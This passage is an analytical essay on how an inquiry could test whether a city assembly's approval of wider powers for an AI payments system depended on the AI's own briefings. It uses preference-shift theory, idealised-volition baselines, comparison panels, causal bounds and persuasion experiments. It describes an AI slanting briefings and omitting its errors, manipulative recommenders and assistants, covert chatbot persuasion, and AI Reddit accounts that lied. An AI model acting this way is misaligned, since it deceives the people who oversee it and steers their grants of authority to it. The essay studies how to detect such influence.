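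Most people would side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues then describe a second case with the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudges. Once the trainer has got her moving, energised Diana does want them, even for times when she is tired and will resent them. Many people would side with energised Diana, the self that the AI brought about. A formula that uses only the elements the two cases share must treat Bob and Diana alike, so if the natural self should judge in one case and the influenced self in the other, the formula will get one of them wrong.

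One objection is that the model must have left something out, such as the fact that conspiracy content misleads people and exercise does not. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on such gaps, but answer that in practice it will be very hard to collect everything that matters morally and express it as rewards. Even if the objection is right, someone has to judge between kinds of influence to distinguish Bob from Diana, and this is the point that matters for approvals.

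Before the briefings, a member of the assembly wants a human to sign every payment. Afterwards, the same member thinks this wastes everybody's time. The member may have learned something, or a slanted account may have won them over, and the change in their preferences looks the same in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing which self judges, and find problems with all of them. If the final self judges, the AI has an incentive to produce a self that is easy to please. If the initial self judges, people can never outgrow their first opinion, and the result depends heavily on the starting date. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist on that date, the AI's best policy is to keep him one. The same problem could arise when the assembly votes a second time, on wider powers for the system. If an inquiry uses the members' views from the week before that vote as its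 starting point, it treats everything they absorbed from earlier briefings as their own outlook.

The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only in ways that every self the person could become would find at least as good as inaction. An approval that members would give both with and without the briefings meets a similar standard. But inaction is the only policy that passes for Bob or Diana, so Diana would never get off the couch. A rule this strict would also cancel any approval whose merits members could see only after learning something from the AI.

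### What replaces the AI

Inaction is easy to define in a model but hard to identify in practice. If the AI had not briefed the city's assembly, for example, somebody else would have. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and advise more caution about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

Some of the same researchers had already tried to make the idea practical. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied software that chooses what an online platform shows its users. They asked what it would mean for a user's tastes to develop "naturally". Their ideal was a user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how their preferences changed. No such user exists, so they substituted one who receives random recommendations. Random items still affect people, but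 no system has chosen them to produce an effect.

The researchers then ran simulated users through several recommenders. One that had learned to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 when the simulated users judged each selection by their preferences at that moment. The same selections scored −0.08 when judged by the users' initial preferences, and −1.09 when judged by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. When the researchers penalised the recommender for moving users away from those two baselines, the three scores became 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The results show how much the assessment of one system can depend on which preferences are used to judge it. They don't measure how much real platforms change people, because the researchers chose the rules for how preferences changed partly so that manipulation would be rewarded. The users' preferences also drifted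 with random recommendations, in the opposite direction from the recommender's push, so a baseline can't simply be a record of what people thought at the beginning.

### Baselines for the city assembly

The inquiry needs a baseline in which the AI system is still a candidate for power but no longer an adviser. Removing the system entirely would leave the assembly with nothing to vote on. The inquiry must also decide whether to keep the trial period, since the payments made during the trial are evidence of how well the system works. Suppose it keeps the trial but replaces the briefings with the thin monthly reports that city officials used to write, and the motion gets 47 votes.

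That result may reflect a flaw in the officials' reports rather than in the AI. Members learned from the accurate briefing how much faster payments had become during the trial. If the old reports never mentioned this, some members in the baseline vote no because they don't know it. The approval then depends on the AI's influence in the sense that it depends on members having learned a relevant fact. Members in the baseline might also vote yes out of ignorance. If an AI's briefings had openly described its worst errors, members who never read them might be more willing to give it power than members who did. People who have had no contact with the AI are therefore not better judges just because they are free of its influence.

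Giving members the same facts from a neutral source deals with part of this problem. Suppose the city auditor puts every fact from the briefings into a plain report, and 56 members vote yes. The facts alone would have swayed nine of the 15 members whom the briefings swayed. The other six responded to something else, such as the system's flattery or fluent style. The motion passes without those six, so the approval depended on the information the AI provided but not on how the AI persuaded members.

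However, "the same facts" could also include those the AI left out. An auditor who repeats only the facts in the selective briefing also omits the three misdirected payments. If the auditor reports those payments too, the nine members might change back, along with three who had supported the motion all along, leaving 44 in favor. If they did, the approval depended on what the AI left out. No auditor is perfectly neutral, since any report short enough to read involves choices. Members may also trust an auditor more than a machine, so more of them might vote for the motion after hearing the same facts from an auditor than from the AI.

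Another option is to imagine that a different AI had written the briefings. This suits the complaint that the system judged its own case, because the other AI isn't asking for power over hospital payments. If the motion still wins 60 votes, the approval didn't depend on this particular system or its maker. It may still have depended on AI influence, because the two systems may share a slant. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested, for example, overestimated figures for AI relative to the alternatives. The different AI is then like the second system that was waiting to present on Friday, and including it in the baseline hides the influence that an inquiry is meant to detect.

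| Who informs the members | Yes votes (hypothetical) | Did the approval depend on what the baseline changes? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system, as happened | 62 | |
| Officials, with their old monthly reports | 47 | Yes |
| The auditor, with the facts in the briefings | 56 | No |
| The auditor, with those facts and the three misdirected payments | 44 | Yes |
| A different AI | 60 | No |

These answers are consistent because each concerns a different change. But a supporter of the system could quote the 56 and an opponent the 47, both accurately. The inquiry should therefore choose a baseline that fits the complaint before anyone knows the numbers. If the complaint is that members relied on a source with a stake in the outcome, the auditor's reports are the right comparison. If the complaint is that the briefings hid something, the comparison has to include what they hid. A baseline with no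 AI adviser suits the broader worry that members would never have considered giving up human sign-off on their own. However, finding that the approval depended on the AI by that baseline would not distinguish manipulation from honest teaching.

### The idealised self as a baseline

All of these baselines contain people who may be ignorant, hurried or biased. Some philosophers prefer to ask what a person would want under ideal conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this as the goal for a superintelligent AI. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky extends this beyond a single missing fact, defining a person's extrapolated volition as what they would want if they knew more, thought faster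 and were more like the person they wish to be. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want in common after developing in this way together.

People still hear the AI's arguments under this baseline. Yudkowsky's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes the idealised people as knowing everything the AI knew and being able to consider all the arguments. An idealised assembly member would have read the briefings, the ledger, the auditor's objections and the replies to them. The baseline removes members' mistakes, so it removes the AI's influence only where that influence worked through a mistake. Yudkowsky's scheme also doesn't count votes as the assembly does, since a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%. An inquiry into the assembly's decision would therefore have to keep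 the real rule of 51 votes and idealise only the voters.

Yudkowsky warns against using the idea carelessly between people. He says nobody should claim to act on a friend's deeper wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, and if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested. An official who overrides a no vote by claiming that wiser versions of the members would have approved is in the same position.

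Yudkowsky also proposes that the further an idealised self is from the real person, the less its "do this" should count, while its "don't" should keep more of its weight. The essay later treats this rule as provisional, but it suits grants of power. Predicting that distant, wiser selves would approve of the payments system is a weak reason to switch it on, but predicting that they would be horrified is a fair reason to wait.

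In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) criticises the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, and doubts that there is a single idealised self to consult. One example is a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hears about the novel may regard it as brainwashing, but would call it an insight after reading it. Whether the idealised self is an egoist depends on whether idealisation includes reading the novel, and either resulting self would think the choice that produced it was right. Idealisation was supposed to solve Bob's problem, but it has the same problem.

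Carlsmith argues that full information doesn't settle the question, because a person could learn the same facts in a different order and arrive at different values. A being that knew everything would also need a mind so much larger than a human's that the original person might not understand its wishes. Someone has to choose among the possible ways of idealising a person's attitudes. The person's present attitudes may conflict, and if they are the basis for the choice, nothing is left to correct them. Using the idealised attitudes instead is circular, and the test is easy to pass, since someone brainwashed by a process will probably endorse it. Carlsmith concludes that imagined selves can advise, but the actual person has to decide which of them to heed.

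These objections don't affect every use of an idealised member. Whether three payments went to the wrong hospital is a factual question, like which box holds the diamond. A member who knew about the payments would be the same person, slightly better informed, and a member who reads the auditor's full report nearly becomes that person. The objections are stronger when the question is how much speed is worth the loss of a human signature, because members may value different things even when they agree on the facts. Carlsmith allows that the various idealised selves might still agree on some points, and near-unanimity among them would carry weight, but there is little reason to expect it on a close vote about a payments system.

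An idealised baseline also cannot be measured, because a city cannot recruit people who have considered all the arguments. It can give real people the officials' old reports, the auditor's version or another AI's briefing and count their votes, but someone would have to predict how the idealised assembly would vote. If the payments system made that prediction, the approval would again depend on the system's own output.

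## Comparing approvers with people the AI did not influence

Real people whom the AI system has never briefed are easier to find than idealised ones. A comparison test counts how many of them would approve automated hospital payments. If about as many approve as in the assembly, the motion would probably have passed anyway. If far fewer do, the approval may have depended on the AI. Both conclusions assume that the two groups would have voted alike if the AI had briefed neither.

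### Running the test

The procedure resembles a medical trial, with the AI's influence in place of the drug:

1. The city chooses a baseline and publishes it before anyone votes, along with the size of difference that would matter.
2. It forms a comparison panel of people who resemble the assembly members.
3. It gives the panel the same motion and a sheet of facts that supporters and opponents of the system both accept, with enough time to study them.
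4. It keeps AI away from the panel. That includes any chatbot the panel might consult, and any assembly member who has read the briefings.
5. The panel votes in secret, and the city compares the two approval rates.

Random assignment is the best way to get similar groups, but the city has to do it before the first briefing goes out. It draws lots to decide which members will receive the AI's briefings and which will receive only the agreed facts. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The groups are hard to keep apart, though, because members of one assembly talk to each other every day.

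After the vote, the city can only match each member with an outsider of similar age, party, budget experience and earlier opinion of automation. Former members or councillors from a nearby city may be better matches than residents who have never been responsible for a budget. Matching can still fail without anyone noticing. If the outsiders would have been six points warier of the motion than the members even without the AI's influence, then the AI did not cause those six points of the difference. The outsiders' votes also have no consequences, so they may think less carefully than people who will have to defend the decision.

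### What 62 votes against 48 can show

Suppose the city convenes a matched panel of 100 people and 48 of them approve, compared with 62 in the assembly. The difference is 14 percentage points. Some of it could be luck, since another 100 equally suitable people might have given 43 votes or 54. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 points.

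A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0 to 28 points. The city therefore has some evidence that the briefings raised approval, but very little idea by how much.

The motion needed 51 votes, so the approval depended on the briefings only if they added at least 12 votes on balance. Given the interval, the motion might have received anywhere from 34 to 62 votes without them. If the city knows nothing else about the members, the chance that fewer than 51 of them would have voted yes is about 64%, which few people would consider high enough to annul a vote.

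With a panel of 1,000 people and the same 48% approval, the interval narrows to about 4 to 24 points. Adding more people would hardly narrow it further, because the assembly has only 100 members, and any 100 people may lean a little further towards a motion than the population they resemble. Matching the panel more closely to the assembly would help more, especially on how members voted on similar questions before the briefings began.

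### How many votes the difference can hide

A difference of 14 points shows only the net effect of the briefings. They may have won over some members and put off others, so they did not necessarily change 14 votes. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much can be learned about the votes won. They define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that a member who received the briefings and voted yes would have voted no without them.

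Nobody can observe this directly, because each member voted only once. But the two approval rates limit it. Let *u* again be the number of members who voted yes only because of the briefings. If the groups are comparable, and if the panel's 48 is exactly right, the assembly divides as follows:

| | Would have voted no without the AI | Would have voted yes without the AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
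| Voted yes | *u* | 62 − *u* | 62 |
| Voted no | 52 − *u* | *u* − 14 | 38 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

No cell can hold fewer than zero people, so *u* lies between 14 and 52. Tian and Pearl give the general rule. Writing *p* for the approval rate with the AI and *q* for the rate without it, when *p* is the larger:

(*p* − *q*) / *p* ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(*p*, 1 − *q*) / *p*

With *p* = 0.62 and *q* = 0.48, the probability is between 23% and 84%. These limits are provably the tightest possible without further assumptions.

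At the lower limit, the briefings persuaded 14 members and put off nobody. At the upper limit, they persuaded 52 and put off 38, so only ten members would have voted yes either way. In both cases, the motion gets 48 votes without the AI. Investigators can therefore leave *u* unresolved if they only need to know whether the motion would have passed, but they must resolve it to find out how many members the AI swayed.

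The range narrows to exactly 14 if we assume what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that the AI never turned a yes into a no. This assumption can fail even if the AI was promoting the motion, because a pushy briefing can irritate people, and an honest one may mention a risk that a supporter had not thought of.

### Why the test cannot settle one member's case

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains the limit with the example of Ann, who has a headache. In a large randomised trial on people like her, 30% of those who took aspirin recovered, compared with 12% of those who did not. These figures are what Ann needs to decide whether to take an aspirin. But if she has already taken one and recovered, they show only that the probability that the aspirin cured her is between 60% and 100%. A larger trial would not narrow this range, because no trial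 can show what happens to one person both with and without the pill.

In the city, likewise, an assembly deciding whether to accept AI briefings in future can use the estimate of 14 points, but an inquiry into whether one councillor's yes vote depended on the briefings can establish only that the probability is between 23% and 84%. Courts often treat a cause as more likely than not when it more than doubles the rate of an outcome, and Dawid and colleagues confirm that this is enough if the groups are comparable. Here the rate rose by a factor of only 1.29, but the probability could still be above 50%, since its upper limit is 84%.

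More information about the members narrows the range. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived tighter limits from measurements of the participants' backgrounds. Suppose the city knows which members favoured automation before the first briefing, and knows the same about the panel:

| Earlier view | Yes votes in the assembly | Yes votes in the panel | Yes votes that depended on the AI |
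|---|---|---|---|
| 50 who favoured automation | 45 | 43 | 2 to 7 |
| 50 who did not | 17 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| All 100 | 62 | 48 | 14 to 24 |

The totals have not changed, but the upper limit has fallen from 52 to 24. The probability that a yes vote depended on the AI is now at least 71% for a former sceptic and at most 16% for an early supporter. These probabilities still describe groups of members, so two former sceptics who voted yes get the same figure even if one of them never opened a briefing.

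Records of what people chose to do can narrow the range further. In another version of the aspirin case, Dawid and colleagues add a survey of people like Ann who decided for themselves whether to take aspirin. Of everyone surveyed, 12% skipped it and recovered. The trial showed that only 12% would recover without aspirin, so all of those people must be among the ones who skipped it. Nobody who took aspirin would have recovered without it, and Ann can therefore be certain that it cured her. A log of who opened the briefings might help the city in the same way. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes how partial knowledge of what causes what can also narrow such ranges.

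### What randomised experiments have found

Researchers have run comparisons of this kind on AI persuasion, though not on votes to give an AI power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. A computer randomly chose whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

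| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement beyond the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

So the AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points. How many votes that would change depends on where people started. Moving everyone from 45 to 58 would change every vote, while moving everyone from 20 to 33 would change none. Of the people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

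When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at the length and speed of a human debater, it lost its lead over coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A panel that receives a good fact sheet therefore receives much of what persuades people. Any remaining difference between the panel and the approvers comes from what the sheet leaves out, such as false claims, repetition and volume. If the sheet includes every claim in the briefings, the test may show almost no difference even though the AI changed many minds.

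The researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026. Among those who replied, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If members vote in the week when they are most convinced, the AI keeps its authority even after their enthusiasm has gone. The panel should therefore vote at the same time as the assembly, and a second vote some months later would be informative. However, the members had six months of briefings, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated contact makes the effects last.

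Their fourth experiment measured actions by letting participants give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Linch objects that results from decisions about fractions of a pound may not carry over to larger donations. A decision about a city's hospitals is even less similar to these small donations.

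Akbulut and colleagues show how much a result depends on what the comparison group receives. Their control group read one-sided cards. The AI did best on finance, where it was more effective than the cards at changing people's beliefs and getting them to stake a bonus on their choice. On public policy it also made people more willing to sign a petition, but not significantly more willing to donate. On health, a model with a hidden goal and no instruction to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views.

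One possible reason is that the health cards claimed to come from focus groups, which may have made them unusually convincing. A fact sheet that is just as persuasive could also hide an AI's influence. The city should test the sheet beforehand on people who have no opinion on the motion, to check that it doesn't push them either way.

Another experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used a neutral AI assistant as the comparison. It randomly assigned 233 people to that assistant or to one of two manipulative ones, and gave them financial or emotional problems to solve. On the emotional problems, 42% of responses shifted to a harmful option after people used the simpler manipulative assistant, compared with 13% after they used the neutral one. Yet 86% of the people who used that manipulative assistant found it helpful,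 as did 87% of those who used the neutral one. The researchers would have missed the manipulative assistant's effect if they had only asked people how good the advice was.

### When advice draws people together

An AI can also influence a vote by making people more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied this with about 1,500 Americans and 30 tasks, including sharing money with a stranger, forecasting share prices and rating a policy that would raise both incomes and inflation. Each person did ten tasks. They said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned either to choose immediately or to talk to a chatbot first.

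The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning. It still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed expected such a chatbot to drive people further apart. The gap between these choices was about one standard deviation without the chatbot and 0.22 standard deviations smaller with it. When the researchers told the chatbot to support people's leanings more strongly, the gap was about as wide as without any chatbot.

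Convergence makes a majority vote weaker evidence, because each vote then reflects less of the member's own judgement and more of a shared source, including its errors. Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure shared errors, so the point about errors is an inference from their result. However, in tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the chatbot did somewhat better, so an assembly's judgement might improve even as its members become less independent.

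If any two members' votes have a correlation of *r*, then *n* votes carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 votes are equivalent to about 17 independent ones. The interval of 0 to 28 points assumed independent votes. If the assembly's votes have this correlation and the panel's have none, the interval widens to between −11 and 39 points, and the city no longer has good evidence that the briefings raised approval. Panel members who debate in one room also influence each other, so it is better to divide them into several groups that never meet.

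The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that an AI never turns a yes into a no. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot moved people who leaned towards a higher choice down by 0.11 standard deviations and those who leaned towards a lower one up by 0.10. With equal numbers in each group, the average would barely have changed, so a comparison test that used only averages would have found almost no influence. The assumption is safer for a system that sends every member the same one-sided briefing than for one that answers each member's own questions.

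### From the laboratory to the assembly

Several writers doubt that these experiments show how persuasive AI is outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI persuades people better than experts do in studies but denies that this carries over to real life. Tadepalli argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these systems, so we should be able to see the results if they were that powerful. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks gaining real influence may be harder than persuading people in a study. Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real effects than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an ordinary person and a typical professional.

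Hackenburg and colleagues suggest some reasons for the gap. Their participants were paid and typically talked with the persuader for 14 minutes. Outside a study, most people would leave the conversation. The number of people a message reaches also varies far more than its persuasiveness, so a less persuasive message can have a larger total effect if more people see it.

These reasons apply less well to an assembly than to a referendum, where they justify doubting that a chatbot could swing the vote. The city's AI system doesn't have to compete for attention, because reading its briefings is part of the members' job, and it has had six months to influence them. On the other hand, members have colleagues, staff and voters who argue back, and they know more about budgets than most people who take surveys. In the experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew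 more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. The results may therefore overstate or understate the AI's influence in an assembly, and only a test on people like its members can show which.

Experiments can also understate how persuasive an AI is, because ethical rules prevent most of them from letting it deceive people. Linch compares two tests of the model GPT-4o on the kind of arguments people post to a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. When contractors rated its arguments for OpenAI, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly let it post on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile. The accounts it posted from lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim.

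Seeing no effects is also weaker evidence than it looks. A two-point effect that remains after ten months would be very hard to detect in an election result, especially if both sides used AI. Detecting it would require a comparison with a similar electorate that AI had not influenced.

### When the panel has met the AI too

Such people are becoming hard to find. Conlon and Schwardmann note that ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026. The city can ask the panel's members to avoid AI during the test, but it cannot undo what they learned from AI beforehand. People who never use AI may still read newspaper articles based on the system's briefings or argue about the motion with a neighbour who uses a chatbot. Officials may also have drafted the fact sheet with AI. Researchers call this contamination, because some of the treatment has reached the comparison group.

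In the simplest case, contamination shrinks the difference between the groups. Suppose a share *c* of the panel has received the same influence as the members, with the same effect. Then:

observed difference = (1 − *c*) × true difference

If the true difference is 14 points and half the panel is contaminated, the test will show a difference of about 7 points. If the whole panel is contaminated, it will show no difference, however strong the influence was. An observed difference of 14 points with 30% contamination implies a true difference of 20 points.

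A clear difference therefore still counts as evidence when some of the panel has met the AI, but the lack of one proves little. Researchers also need about four times as many people to detect a difference half as large, and the assembly cannot supply 400 members.

The formula assumes that the panel's exposure pushed in the same direction as the briefings. A panel that had been using a rival company's chatbot might have learned to distrust the city's system. The panel's low approval would then reflect the chatbot's influence, and the test would exaggerate the effect of the briefings. The city should ask panel members which systems they use, though members may not remember what they learned from each one.

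Contamination is less of a problem if the city only wants to know what one set of briefings did. It can choose at random who receives them, even if everyone uses chatbots at home. Both groups are then exposed to the same background influence, and the difference between them comes from the briefings. But the test would not measure the background influence itself. If years of contact with AI have made everyone more willing to give up human sign-off, both groups will approve more often and the difference between them may stay the same. This kind of test suits a complaint about one system and its maker, but not the broader worry that people would never have considered the idea without AI.

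### Substitutes for an uninfluenced panel

One alternative is surveys from before AI was common. Suppose that in 2021, 40% of residents told a polling company they would let software move public money without a signature. The system could not have influenced them, but they also knew nothing of its trial period and may have been picturing much worse software. The 22-point gap between them and the assembly therefore combines the effect of the briefings with the effects of five years of news and real improvements in the technology. Old surveys are more useful for checking a claim that people have always been in favour.

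Another option is to recruit people who rarely use AI, or to use a whole community where few people do. But people often avoid AI because they distrust it, which would also lead them to vote against giving it power. A panel of such people would reject the motion for reasons unrelated to the briefings, so the comparison would exaggerate the AI's influence. People who rarely use AI may also respond to it differently. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly converged more after talking to the chatbot than people who used it less.

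Similar problems arise if the city draws its panel from a distant community, because it could mistake different habits of mind for the effect of the AI. When Akbulut and colleagues compared how often people in different countries changed their beliefs or acted on them, India differed significantly from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Britain and the United States differed significantly from each other in only five of 14.

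Some researchers replace people with language models that play the part of voters. These simulated voters cost little, and the city could specify that they have never heard of the payments system. But *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that such simulations are unrealistic and cannot reliably model what people believe. When Akbulut and colleagues added artificial conversations to their real ones, the AI used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants than with real people, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently.

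Simulated voters are also a product of AI, so they can't provide a baseline free of AI influence. All the models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI when estimating salaries. If the model behind a simulated panel also overrates AI, the panel may approve too readily, which would make the briefings look harmless. Simulations are still useful for finding a confusing question or a missing fact before the real panel meets.

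The best substitute is a group of a few hundred people that the city recruits before it introduces an AI adviser. The city can record their views on delegating decisions to software and pay them to stay away from the system and its briefings. They will still encounter AI elsewhere, but the city will know what they thought at the start and can ask them regularly which AI tools they have been using. If the city waits until someone challenges the vote, it will have to rely on people who happen not to have been exposed to the system.

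## Tracking how approvers' views moved

The assembly members can also serve as their own comparison if someone asks for their views before the AI system starts briefing them. A tracking test records those views, logs what each member reads and hears from the system, and checks whether the views then move towards the system's position.

### Recording views before the first briefing

For the motion on automated hospital payments, the city could run the test like this:

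1. Some weeks before the first briefing, each member answers in private whether they would approve the motion, and how strongly on a scale from 0 to 10. They answer more than once, so that the city learns how much their answers vary anyway.
2. An office independent of the system's maker logs every briefing that a member opens and every conversation that a member has with the system. It also notes which side each one favours.
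3. Members answer the same questions in the same words at regular intervals, and again at the vote. A comparison panel without AI briefings answers on the same days.
4. The city looks for movement towards the system's position, and checks whether members with more exposure moved further.

Members should answer in private because someone who has publicly opposed a motion may be reluctant to change sides. The check on exposure also needs care. Members who are already warming to automation may choose to open more briefings, so a link between reading and enthusiasm would not show that the reading caused the enthusiasm. The city can avoid this problem by randomly choosing how many briefings to send each member, then comparing members by the number sent, whether or not they opened them.

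### Thirty-one changes of mind

Suppose 45 of the 100 members approved of the motion before the briefings. By the time of the vote, 24 others had moved to yes and seven of the 45 had moved to no:

| | Voted yes | Voted no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved before the briefings | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Did not approve before the briefings | 24 | 31 | 55 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The net change is 24 − 7 = 17 votes. The gross change, which counts everyone who moved, is 24 + 7 = 31. The net change determines whether the motion passes, but it can be small or zero even when many people change their minds.

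Rodriguez-Vega, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Opinion*, showed 120 people aged 14 to 17 a live 25-minute debate about AI and disinformation between three AI characters: a social advocate, a legislator who favoured rules and an optimist from industry. The teenagers then questioned the characters for 20 minutes. Before and after the session, they chose what the priority in governing AI should be, such as education, freedom or strict limits, and 38.4% changed their choice. But as many moved towards strict limits as moved away, so comparing only the totals for that option would have shown no change.

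Rodriguez-Vega and colleagues conclude that a fluent AI debate breaks up people's earlier preferences. Their design cannot establish this, because it had no control group that watched human speakers and none that watched no debate. They also relied on a single multiple-choice question, and a teenager torn between two options might choose differently an hour later for no particular reason. The human moderator who ran the session may also have made the AI speakers seem more credible.

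Small average changes can also hide opposite movements over longer periods. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day for a month. Their average agreement that an AI could be a friend rose only from 2.73 to 3.05 on a five-point scale. Five people came to agree, while two went from disagreeing to disagreeing strongly.

### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

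Some of the 31 members might have changed their minds without the briefings, and the panel helps to show how many. Suppose its approval rose from 45 to 48 over the same six months. Then:

(62 − 45) − (48 − 45) = 17 − 3 = 14 points

Comparing the final votes, 62 against 48, also gives 14 points because the two groups started level. Comparing the changes is more useful when the groups start at different levels. If the second group had been warier and had gone from 39 to 42, comparing the final votes would give 20 points, but comparing the changes would still give 14. Economists call comparing the changes difference-in-differences.

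It assumes that the members' approval would also have risen by three points without the briefings. This is weaker than assuming that both groups would have voted alike, but it can still be false. If the mayor lobbied only the members, and the dinners won five votes, the briefings added nine points, not 14. The answers from before the first briefing offer a partial check. If the two groups' approval had been changing by similar amounts for some time, it is more likely that this would have continued. But this check would miss dinners that began in the same week as the briefings. The AI must also not have influenced the panel, or the subtraction removes part of the AI's effect.

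Views can drift even when nobody tries to change them, and they drift differently on different questions. In *The Neural Basis of Changing Social Norms through Persuasion*, participants twice rated 48 social norms and 48 beliefs that the researchers had made no attempt to change. Agreement rose significantly for the norms but not for the beliefs. The panel therefore has to answer the same question as the members, not just a similar one about technology.

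The panel's individual changes also help the city estimate how many members would have switched without the briefings. Suppose ten of the panel's 100 people moved to yes and seven moved to no. The city should then expect that about ten of the 24 members who moved to yes, and all seven who moved to no, would have switched anyway. The records cannot show which ten those were. The members who switched are also not the same group as those whose votes depended on the AI. If the briefings reassured a wavering supporter who would otherwise have voted no, the records show no change.

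With these figures, the standard error of the 14-point estimate is

√(31 − 17²/100 + 17 − 3²/100) ≈ 6.7 points,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 points. That is hardly narrower than the interval from the final votes alone. The earlier records protect the city against a badly matched panel more than they sharpen its estimate.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A large field experiment has used repeated measurements like these to study an AI that people had in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones, such as web search and voice. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three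 groups:

| Group | People | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued against the person's view on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening |
| Single conversation | 632 | Behaved normally for eight weeks, after which a survey chatbot argued openly against the person's view |
| Control | 1,106 | Behaved normally |

A universal basic income is a regular government payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits into conversations about jobs and money. They told the chatbot to argue for it in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and not to mention it if no opportunity arose. The participants had stated their views several times before the eight weeks began. They answered one question on basic income every week and three at the end, when 2,566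 responded.

The hidden arguments shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the hidden arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden arguments had no detectable effect in any of the weekly surveys, and the estimates did not grow over time.

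One reason is that people in the stealth group rarely saw the arguments. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics partway through to create more openings. The passages that named basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

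The rarity of persuasive conversations only partly explains the small effect. Velez and colleagues used each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. In the stealth group, the third of people with the most predicted openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. After adjusting for people whom the arguments never reached, the researchers still estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations on the rest.

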